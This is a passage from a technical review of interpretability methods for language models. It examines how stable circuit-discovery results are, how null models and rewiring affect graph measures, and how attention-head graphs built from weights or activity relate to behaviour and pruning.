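Small technical choices can change the result. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) used the task of completing a range of years with a later year. In one Llama model, changing two EAP-IG settings reduced the overlap with a reference circuit to a Jaccard index of 0.086. The new settings combined scores across examples by their median instead of their sum, and replaced activity with values from a corrupted prompt instead of an average. Because both settings changed together, the comparison does not show which mattered more.

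ACDC has a similar problem, although many researchers regard it as nearly deterministic. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) found that ACDC's circuits varied substantially with changes only to the order in which it tested heads within a layer. This order doesn't affect the model's computation, but it determines which of several interchangeable heads the search keeps.

Better scoring can remove some of this variation. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) confirmed that EAP-IG finds different circuits when researchers draw new examples of the same task. A proposed alternative, CEAP, gave circuits that were generally at least as stable and about as faithful. The study also found that differently worded templates activate different circuits, so averaging over templates could produce a graph that describes none of them well.

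Some differences between prompts do seem to reflect how the model works. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) divided addition problems into 64 types by the number of digits in each number, scored every edge of Gemma-2-2B on each type, and linked two types if the rank correlation between their edge scores was at least 0.6. The types formed about five families, and problems with a longer first number were in a different family from those with a longer second number. Swapping the two numbers could also change the model's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points, although the sum is the same.

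These families are better evidence of different mechanisms than low overlap alone, because they match differences in accuracy. But the number of families depends on the correlation cut-off. At 0.4 there is only one, and as the cut-off approaches 1 every type becomes its own family. Testing each family's circuit on the other families' problems would show whether the differences matter for the computation.

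Circuits extracted from trained models are more stable than those from untrained ones. Wang and colleagues altered between 10 and 90% of a set of arithmetic problems, extracted a new circuit each time and compared its edges with the original circuit's. The overlap was substantially higher in a trained model than in one with random weights, even before fine-tuning, when the trained model usually answered wrongly. EAP-IG therefore finds some structure that comes from training, but that structure does not necessarily produce correct answers.

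### Comparing networks of different density

Brain-scan researchers have faced the same problem. Van Wijk and colleagues warned in 2010 against directly comparing brain networks of different density. Many graph measures change with density regardless of how the connections are arranged, so a group of patients can appear to have less efficient brains only because their scans produced fewer connections above the cut-off.

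A common remedy is to adjust the cut-off until all the networks have the same density. But circuits of equal density may reproduce their behaviours unequally well, because a behaviour that depends on many weak edges will need a larger circuit than one that depends on a few strong edges. The comparison between ACDC and EAP-IG at equal size was an extreme case of this.

Matching circuits on either faithfulness or size leaves them different on the other. If they are matched on density, density can't be reported as a difference between them. One option is to match circuits on faithfulness and measure how far each departs from random graphs of its own size.

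### What different random graphs rule out

A null model is a set of randomised graphs that keep some properties of the real one. Researchers typically generate hundreds or thousands of them, compute the measure on each and express the result as

z = (value in the real graph − average in the random graphs) / standard deviation in the random graphs

A z-score of 5 means the real graph's value is five standard deviations above the average for the random graphs. The interpretation of this difference depends on which of the real graph's properties the random graphs kept.

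The simplest random baseline draws the same number of edges at random from the full model. In the copying experiment, each circuit did better on the task than all 100 random sets drawn for it. This rules out the possibility that any set of that many edges would have done as well. Such sets are a poor baseline for density, though, because they don't match the circuit's number of nodes. The concept experiment may have had the same problem. In Pythia-1.4b, 2,277 random edges would touch nearly all 410 nodes and have a density of about 0.014, compared with 0.036 for the real circuits.

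A stricter method keeps the nodes and the number of edges but places the edges at random. All the random graphs then have the same density as the circuit, so density can't differ from the baseline. Global efficiency, core numbers and centrality can still differ from their values in the random graphs, which would show that the edges are not arranged at random. But the difference might only be due to some nodes having many more edges than others.

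Degree-preserving rewiring controls for this by keeping the number of edges at each node. It works in four steps:

1. Pick two edges at random, a→b and c→d.
2. Exchange their end points to give a→d and c→b.
3. Reject the exchange if it would create a duplicate edge or connect a node to itself.
4. Repeat many times, until little of the original arrangement remains.

In the toy circuit, one possible exchange replaces I→A and B→M with I→M and B→A. Every node keeps the same number of incoming and outgoing edges. With edge directions ignored, density is still 0.467, global efficiency 0.722 and the mean core number 1.83. These three measures therefore can't distinguish the new circuit from the original, even though B now feeds A.

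No transformer could run this rewired circuit, because it connects A and B, which are heads in the same layer. Another exchange replaces I→A and M→O with I→O and M→A, which creates a loop between A and M. A fourth method prevents both problems by also rejecting any exchange that makes an edge run backwards or connects two heads in the same layer.

With this rule, no exchange is possible in the toy circuit. Heads can only receive input from I, so the three edges leaving I must go to A, B and C. The heads must supply the three inputs to M, and M must feed O. The order of the layers and the number of edges at each node determine the whole graph, so they also determine every measure of its shape. Larger circuits allow more alternative graphs, but it is worth checking how many before interpreting a z-score.

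| What the random graphs keep | What a clear difference from them would show |
|---|---|
| Number of edges | The circuit is not an arbitrary set of edges, but it may just use fewer components |
| Numbers of nodes and edges | The arrangement is not random, but perhaps only because some nodes have many edges |
| Incoming and outgoing edges of each node | It matters which nodes connect, but perhaps only because of layer order |
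| Edges of each node and layer order | The circuit prefers some connections among those a transformer allows |

Even the last result would describe the graph, not the model's computation. To show that the preferred connections matter to that computation, researchers would still have to test the effect of removing them or use them to predict the model's behaviour.

### Feedforward loops in 99 attribution graphs

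Michael J. Kenney's Circuit-Motifs, a February 2026 study of attribution graphs, shows how much results depend on the random graphs used for comparison. Neuronpedia (2026), a website for exploring models' internals, lists it among its community projects. The study looks for motifs, which are small wiring patterns that occur more often than chance would produce. Biologists developed this approach to study how genes regulate one another. Kenney counted every three-node pattern in 99 attribution graphs of 24 to 433 nodes and compared each graph with 1,000 rewired versions.

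Feedforward loops, in which A feeds C both directly and through B, gave the clearest result. They were more common than in the random graphs in all 99 cases, with an average z-score of 25.7. Simple chains, in which A feeds B and B feeds C, were more common in 97% of cases.

Kenney describes the rewiring as preserving the number of edges into and out of each node and the direction from earlier to later layers. The other results don't fit this description, because patterns with edges running both ways between two nodes were far rarer in the real graphs than in the random ones, with average z-scores of about −15 to −17 for five of these patterns. Real attribution graphs have no such edges. Random graphs that strictly kept the order of the layers would have had none either, so there would have been no difference to measure.

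This mistake would also inflate the main result. In a graph without cycles, three nodes that all share edges can only form a feedforward loop. In a random graph with cycles and two-way edges, such triples can form several other patterns, so fewer of them are feedforward loops. Part of the high z-score is therefore probably due to the model running in one direction. Repeating the count with strictly ordered random graphs would show how much of the z-score remains.

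The z-scores also grew with graph size. The rank correlation between the score for feedforward loops and the number of edges was 0.86. Kenney removed this correlation by scaling each graph's vector of z-scores to the same length. After this correction, the profiles for different kinds of task, such as arithmetic and recalling facts, were very similar. The motif profile thus seems to describe attribution graphs in general better than it describes what a model is doing on a given prompt.

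### A fly larva's wiring against its random versions

In *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome*, Therianos (2026) used a series of null models to study a network's behaviour as well as its structure. A connectome is a complete map of the connections between neurons. Therianos simulated a fixed network of the 2,825 neurons that form a strongly connected core in a fruit fly larva, with about 109,000 connections. Therianos did not fit any individual neuron's properties to data, so any difference between simulations came from the wiring and its weights.

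The main comparison was with 1,000 rewired networks that kept every neuron's numbers of incoming and outgoing connections, its total outgoing weight and the overall set of weights. These networks reproduced most of the real network's general behaviour. One measure compares the largest amplification in a single step with the long-run amplification. It was 1.325 for the real wiring, 1.309 on average for the rewired networks and 2.079 for a network of the same size and density with random weights. As Therianos points out, the match is partly built in, because keeping the outgoing weights also fixes a related property of the network. The rewired networks were also close to the real one in the number of independent patterns of activity they can carry, a measure with no such built-in link.

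Meanwhile, the real wiring was far more modular than the rewired versions, with a score of 0.499 compared with 0.090 for a typical one. Clustering and several other graph measures were also higher than in all 1,000 rewired networks. A graph measure can therefore differ greatly from its random value while the network's overall response hardly changes.

The exact wiring did affect where activity went. When input entered through only a few neurons, activity spread through about a fifth of the real network but two-thirds of a rewired one. This difference remained when the rewired networks also kept the number of connections between each pair of cell types. The real network's four dominant activity patterns also had 44% of their strength in the mushroom body, the larva's learning centre, compared with an average of 21% in the rewired networks.

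Therianos withdrew one promising result about a brain region that processes smells because random groups of the same number of neurons often gave equally extreme values. Circuit studies could check hubs the same way, by comparing a group of central components with random groups of equal size. The larval simulation's percentages don't carry over to transformers, because it contains feedback loops and is not a measurement of a living brain. Its method can still be applied to them, and the natural equivalent of keeping the number of edges between cell types would be to keep the number between each pair of layers.

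### What a claim about a graph should declare

*A Path Already Walked*, a 2026 workshop paper, sets out what researchers should specify before they apply measures from brain science to transformers. It reports no experiments. It argues that without these details, claims about a graph mainly reflect how someone prepared the data. The list covers:

- what the nodes are, and which prompts define the graph
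- how effects become edges, including what happens to negative effects
- whether the measure uses edge directions, and if not, that the researcher dropped them
- the threshold or target density, and how to treat pairs with no path between them
- the null model, which should keep the architecture, density, number of edges at each node and layer order
- the behaviour that the graph should predict

The paper also proposes eight tests and says in advance what would count against each claim.

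| Claim to test | The claim fails if |
|---|---|
| Networks combine short paths with tight local clusters more than random graphs do | The combination is no stronger than in random graphs, and hubs add nothing to predictions from single units |
| Well-connected components connect mainly to one another | Rewired graphs show this as much, or these components are no more important than chance predicts |
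| Groups in the graph match known functions | The match is no better than chance |
| A mixture of routing rules predicts behaviour better than any single rule | A single rule does as well |
| Motif profiles group fine-tuned models by behaviour | The grouping disappears with properly calibrated random graphs |
| Nodes that should be best for steering the network match those that patching identifies | The two sets have nothing in common |
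| Trained models balance efficiency and computing cost better than comparable networks | Other reasonable definitions of cost remove the effect |
| Connectivity moves between recurring states as the model processes text | The states don't predict behaviour on new data |

These conditions are stricter than requiring a high z-score because most also require a link to function or behaviour. The paper's worked example is stricter still, because a measure fails if it predicts nothing beyond what the number of components predicts. If the test also controlled for the number of edges, density could not pass, because the numbers of components and edges completely determine it. Core numbers, efficiency and centrality could pass, but no study of circuits has yet tested them this way.

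The list does not include repeated extractions, though the results on copying suggest it should. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends extracting at least three circuits for each condition, or five for models with a billion parameters or more, and keeping the edges that appear in most of them. Researchers who only need a summary measure could instead compute it on every circuit and report the spread, which would show whether two behaviours differ more than two extractions of the same behaviour.

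## Graphs of attention heads built from weights or activity

A circuit or attribution graph starts from one behaviour or prompt, but some researchers instead draw a single graph of a whole model before choosing a task. Edges in a weight graph measure how strongly the trained weights would let one component affect another, so two components can be connected even if nothing ever passes between them. Edges in an activity graph, which brain researchers call a functional graph, measure how similarly two components behave while the model processes text. Components can behave similarly without passing anything to each other.

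### Early work on small networks

Davis, Bhatt and colleagues (2019), in *On Network Science and Mutual Information for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, drew graphs of very small networks trained to classify iris flowers and banknotes. The nodes were neurons, and each edge was weighted by the mutual information between two neurons in neighbouring layers, which measures how much the activity of one reveals about the activity of the other. They computed betweenness centrality and looked for communities, which are groups of nodes with more edges among themselves than chance would produce. In one network, only three of the five neurons in the last hidden layer were central, because the other two had zero activity. Centrality correctly identified the two inactive neurons, but checking their activity directly would have shown the same thing.

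A version of the k-core adapted to neural networks followed in 2020. The standard version is useless when every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next. If two such layers have 120 and 84 neurons, each neuron in the larger layer has 84 neighbours and each neuron in the smaller one has 120. Repeatedly removing neurons with fewer than k neighbours therefore leaves both layers intact up to k = 84 and removes them entirely at k = 85. Every neuron has a core number of 84, and training doesn't change it.

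Limnios, Dasoulas and colleagues (2020), in *Hcore-Init*, computed core numbers by adding up the weights of a neuron's edges instead of counting the edges, with separate graphs for positive and negative weights. They trained small image classifiers briefly, used the core numbers to draw new starting weights, and continued training from those. The new weights were further from zero on average for neurons with high core numbers. The best accuracy rose from 64.6% to 65.2% on one set of small photographs, from 32.6% to 33.5% on a harder set, and from 98.7% to 98.9% on handwritten digits.

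These gains are small, and each is the best result from six lengths of initial training. On the digits, three of the six lengths gave worse results than the standard method. Limnios and colleagues did not try ranking neurons by total weight alone, so it is unclear whether the peeling helped.

La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks via Complex Networks*, used a simpler measure, node strength, which is the sum of the weights on all edges into and out of a neuron. They trained hundreds to thousands of small networks on handwritten digits and sorted them by accuracy. The weights had nearly the same distribution in accurate and inaccurate networks, but node strengths were more spread out in the more accurate ones.

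Some of the less accurate networks had stopped training early, so the spread may reflect the length of training rather than accuracy. Node strength also adds positive and negative weights, so a neuron with weights of +5 and −5 has a strength of zero, the same as a neuron with no connections.

The same group later pointed out a more basic problem in *Deep Neural Networks via Complex Network Theory* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024). Measures computed from weights alone leave out the data. The group therefore multiplied each weight by the activity that real inputs produce, so that a large weight on the output of a neuron that is always off contributes nothing.

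### Two graphs of the same model

*Transformer Connectomics* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) builds graphs from both weights and activity for the same language models, with attention heads as nodes. No weights directly connect one head to another, because heads pass information through the residual stream. The strength of a connection therefore has to be measured by how well one head's output lines up with what another takes as input.

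Let V_A be the matrix that turns the input of head A into what the head adds to the stream, and let Q_B be the matrix that determines where head B attends. Then

weight(A→B) = ‖V_A Q_B‖ + ‖V_A Q_Bᵀ‖ + ‖V_A V_B‖

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The three terms cover the effect of A on B's queries, keys and values. The total is zero if A adds information only in directions that B does not use. Edges run only to later layers, so this graph is directed and acyclic, like a circuit. Wang's group of 30 copying heads in GPT-2 small also came from a graph built from weights, so such graphs can point to components that matter.

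The formula also depends on the size of the weights. V and Q are each the product of two weight matrices, so every term contains four weight matrices, and doubling all the weights in a model makes every edge 16 times stronger. In GPT-2 small, the strongest edge was about 100,000 times stronger after training than in the same network with random weights. Larger weights alone could account for much of that increase. A head with unusually large output weights also has strong edges to all later heads and can look like a hub without any specific connection to them.

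To build the activity graph, Li and colleagues ran each model on a large sample of general text. At every token, they measured the length of each head's output vector (how much the head adds to the residual stream), then correlated these lengths for every pair of heads.

The graphs built from weights and from activity barely agree. Across all pairs of heads in different layers, the correlation between the two kinds of edge was −0.03 in GPT-2 small, 0.00 in Pythia-160m and 0.08 in Llama-3.1-8B. We might expect closer agreement if heads mostly passed information along the strongest connections in the weights.

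The agreement is better within parts of some models, but those parts differ between models. It reached 0.20 in the middle and last thirds of GPT-2 small. In Pythia-160m, which has the same number of layers and heads, it was 0.40 in the first third and −0.07 in the last. Even 0.40 means that the weights account for only 16% of the variation in activity edges. A hub in one graph may not be a hub in the other, because a strong connection may go unused on ordinary text and two heads can vary together without any strong connection between them.

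### Heads that share an input

Two heads can vary together simply because they take their input from the same residual stream. The toy circuit makes this easy to see. Suppose the output of I varies from text to text. Each of the three heads passes it on with some random variation of its own, equal in variance to the signal. M adds up the three heads, and O passes on the total. The correlations are then:

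| Pair | Edge in the circuit? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| M and O | Yes | 1.00 |
| I and M | No | 0.87 |
| I and O | No | 0.87 |
| Each head and M | Yes | 0.82 |
| Each head and O | No | 0.82 |
| I and each head | Yes | 0.71 |
| Any two heads | No | 0.50 |

If we keep the pairs with a correlation above 0.8, the activity graph has nine edges. Five of them do not exist in the circuit. The graph also lacks the three edges from I to the heads, which carry the entire signal.

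The global efficiency of this activity graph is 0.80, compared with 0.722 for the circuit, although the signal takes the same route. Efficiency treats every edge as a step that a signal can take, but an edge in an activity graph only means that two heads behave similarly. A path from A through M to B means that A behaves like M and M behaves like B. The path exists even though A cannot send anything to B, since both heads are in the same layer.

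One remedy is to subtract the part of each component's activity that the shared input predicts. In the toy circuit, subtracting the effect of I reduces the correlation between any two heads to zero. But each head then has a correlation of 0.58 with both M and O, so we still can't tell the direct connection from the indirect one.

Shared input is harder to correct for in real models. Li and colleagues call it the dominant artefact in their setting and write that it inflates correlations within a layer by orders of magnitude. They correct for it by subtracting whatever the length of the residual stream predicts. That length is one number per token, but the stream in GPT-2 small has 768 numbers per token, and heads can share any of them. Their notation also suggests that they measured the length before the first layer. If so, the correction would miss what later heads share because of earlier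 ones. Correlations within layers were still strong after the correction.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the attention heads in each layer are split into groups of four, and each group shares the weights that produce its keys and values. In one test, the average absolute correlation between two heads in the same layer was 0.36 if they shared these weights and 0.18 if they did not. The activity graph therefore reflects a real part of the model's design, but these edges join heads that run in parallel and can't pass information to one another.

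### Recovering a known circuit

Li and colleagues also tested whether activity alone could recover a circuit that other researchers had found by patching. The circuit names who receives an object in GPT-2 small, and it has 26 heads in seven classes, such as induction heads. Li and colleagues divided the activity graph into communities without using the class labels, then used normalised mutual information to measure how well the communities matched the classes. This score is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they match perfectly.

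The score was 0.41 with plain correlations and 0.37 with the corrected ones, compared with 0.05 for a network with random weights. Some agreement arises by chance when 26 heads fall into seven classes, so a fairer baseline keeps the communities fixed and shuffles the class labels among the heads. The average score was then about 0.17. The real scores are still clearly higher, so the communities contain information about the classes.

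But this information could be little more than the layer each head is in. In the published circuit, all four induction heads are in layers 5 and 6 (counting from 0), and all eight backup heads are in layers 9 to 11. If we ignore activity and divide the model's 12 layers into two, three or four equal blocks, the scores are 0.43, 0.57 and 0.66, all higher than the activity graph's score.

Shuffling the labels does not control for this, because it moves classes between layers. A stricter test would shuffle labels only among heads in the same or neighbouring layers. Activity communities have not yet been shown to reveal more about this circuit than depth does.

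### Small-world structure and reasoning

A small-world network combines tight local clusters with short paths between distant nodes. Some brain studies have linked this structure to higher intelligence. In *Looking Inside LLMs*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for the same link in language models.

They gave each model 400 abstract puzzles with hidden rules and recorded every attention head's queries, averaged over the tokens of each answer. To compare two heads, they searched for combinations of the numbers in one head's queries that correlate with combinations of the numbers in the other's, then added up the correlations after a transformation that gives strong ones more weight. They kept the top 25% of pairs as edges, so every graph has a density of 0.25 and density can't explain differences between models.

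The index compares each graph with random graphs in which every head keeps its number of edges:

small-world index = (C / C_random) × (E / E_random)

Here E is global efficiency and C is the clustering coefficient, which is the share of pairs of a node's neighbours that have an edge between them, averaged over all nodes. An index above 1 means that clustering and efficiency together are higher than in the random graphs.

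The efficiency half of the formula can hardly raise the index. At a density of 0.25, efficiency can't exceed (1 + 0.25)/2, or 0.625. In a random graph of 1,024 heads with evenly spread edges, two unconnected heads share about 64 neighbours, so nearly every pair is within two steps and efficiency is already at this limit. Unless the edges are spread very unevenly, index values well above 1 must come from clustering.

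The table shows results for the easier of two puzzle levels. The loss falls as the model assigns the right answer a higher probability, so lower is better.

| Model | Loss per token | Small-world index |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.082 | 1.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.095 | 1.59 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.098 | 1.38 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.114 | 1.22 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.138 | 1.19 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.169 | 0.92 |

The two columns rank the models in the same order, and this also holds on the harder puzzles. But the models fall in the same order by size. Larger models reason better and differ from smaller ones in many other ways, any of which could affect the graph. The second comparison, of seven checkpoints from the training of Pythia-6.9B, has the same problem. The index rose and the loss fell from each checkpoint to the next, but any quantity that increases steadily during training would show the same pattern.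 A better test would compare models of equal size and training but unequal reasoning ability.

The name "small-world" doesn't fit some of these graphs well. On both levels of puzzle, the index was below 1 at six of the seven Pythia checkpoints, so clustering and efficiency together were lower than in the random graphs. The reported spread over three runs is also hard to interpret. At the first checkpoint it is 0.85 around a mean of 0.68, which would be larger than most of the differences if both numbers are in the same units, though the perfect ordering suggests they may not be.

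Similarity graphs also have some clustering built in. If heads A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and so do B and C, then A and C must have a correlation of at least 0.62. Swapping edges at random does not preserve this constraint, so a similarity graph is more clustered than its randomised versions even if its clusters have no function. A better null model would randomise the activity and rebuild the graph from it.

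Shared input is an even greater concern here than in Li and colleagues' work, because a head computes its queries directly from the residual stream, before it has moved any information. Two heads in the same layer apply different weights to the same input, so their queries can be similar even if the heads do unrelated things. The clusters may therefore largely follow the layers, and a rising index could mean only that the stream differs more between layers in better models. Huang and colleagues do not report how closely their communities match the layers.

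### Are important heads connectors?

People often think of hubs as connectors that join otherwise separate parts of a network. Huang and colleagues provide evidence against this picture for activity graphs. They divided the graph of Llama-3.2-3B into communities and gave each head a bridge score:

bridge score = 1 − Σ (share of the head's edge weight that goes to community k)²

A head's bridge score is 0 if all its edges are in one community and 0.75 if they are spread evenly over four. Each head's importance was estimated from the slope of the loss when its output is scaled slightly up or down. Of the most important quarter of heads, 89.3% had a bridge score at or below the median, compared with 36.9% of the rest.

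Important heads thus tend to resemble the heads of one group rather than many. This fits the yeast networks, where most essential hubs belonged to dense groups. Important heads may still have many edges, since even a head with hundreds of edges has a bridge score of 0 if they all stay within its community.

The result also does not show that important heads fail to pass information between parts of the model. A high bridge score means that a head's queries resemble those of many different heads. Such a head may respond to something general that many others also respond to, such as position in the text, in which case the model could lose it with little damage. A head that passes information from one part of a circuit to another need not resemble the heads in either part. Testing whether these connecting heads matter would require computing the bridge score on a graph whose edges carry signals,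 such as a component circuit.

Depth could explain some of the gap, since both importance and community membership may vary by layer. The comparison also covers only one model. A head's core score is the share of its edge weight that stays in its own community. Of the important heads, 49.4% had a core score above the median, compared with 23.8% of the others. This result is harder to interpret because only 30% of all heads were above the median, when about half should be. Either many heads had tied scores or the cut-off was not the median of all heads.

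### The pruning test

Huang and colleagues then tested whether heads with low bridge scores and high core scores are worth protecting during pruning, which makes a model smaller by setting some of its weights to zero. They used the two scores to decide how many weights each layer and each head should lose, and two existing methods, SparseGPT and Wanda, to choose which weights to remove. They measured the damage by perplexity on Wikipedia text, which is lower when the model predicts the text better.

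Their method gave the lowest perplexity for all six models. The results for Qwen3-8B with 70% of its weights removed show where the benefit came from:

| How many weights each part loses | SparseGPT | Wanda |
|---|---|---|
| The same share everywhere | 30.1 | 71.1 |
| Best existing alternative | 25.1 | 57.3 |
| By layer scores only | 30.3 | 58.3 |
| By head scores only | 40.1 | 97.6 |
| By both | 20.1 | 52.6 |

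With both pruning methods, using the head scores alone gave worse results than treating all heads alike. This fits poorly with the hypothesis, because protecting the heads that a model needs should help. The head scores did help once the layer scores had set how much to prune from each layer. Huang and colleagues conclude that the layer scores provide the main signal and the head scores refine it.

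But a layer score is the average over the heads in a layer, and it determines how the whole layer is pruned, including the MLP block, which is not in the graph. The score could work mainly because it varies with depth. The best existing alternative for Wanda removes fewer weights from early layers and more from late ones, and it did slightly better than the layer scores alone. Shuffling the head scores within each layer while keeping the layer scores would show whether it matters which heads are protected.

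The evidence is weaker for reasoning than for text prediction. Huang and colleagues gave the pruned Qwen3-8B six kinds of grid puzzle and counted how often its answer had the wrong shape. On all six, the model made fewer such errors when pruned with their method than with plain SparseGPT, but on five the difference was smaller than the standard deviation over three runs.

### Overlapping measures and a supporting role for efficiency

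Studies of activity and attention often report several graph measures together, which raises the question of how much each one adds. In *A Unified Geometric Space for Topological Alignment*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) computed five measures on 62,480 graphs from 151 transformers, where each graph describes one attention head. The nodes are positions in the input, and the edges show how strongly the head would attend from one position to another based only on their positions.

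Clustering, global efficiency and average path length had rank correlations with one another above 0.7 in absolute value, so they are not three independent findings. Modularity and the spread in the number of neighbours overlapped less, with correlations below 0.5. Efficiency was the only one of Yao and colleagues' four measures in this set, so the exact figures don't carry over to circuits. Chen and colleagues also warn that completely different computations can produce identical values, as in the AND and OR example.

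In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) recorded the length of each head's output vector while models answered ten school mathematics problems. For every pair of heads, they estimated how much information about the next step comes only from the two heads together, which they call composition, and how much both heads carry separately, which they call preservation. Graphs with composition scores as edges tended to have higher global efficiency than graphs with preservation scores, which tended to divide more clearly into communities.

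They report this in an appendix rather than as main evidence, because the values depend on how the graph is built. They base their claim that composition matters for reasoning on experiments that remove heads. In five models, accuracy fell faster when they first removed the heads with the most composition than when they first removed those with the most preservation, and typically faster than when they removed heads at random. The composition heads were concentrated away from the outermost layers, so depth could again explain part of the difference.
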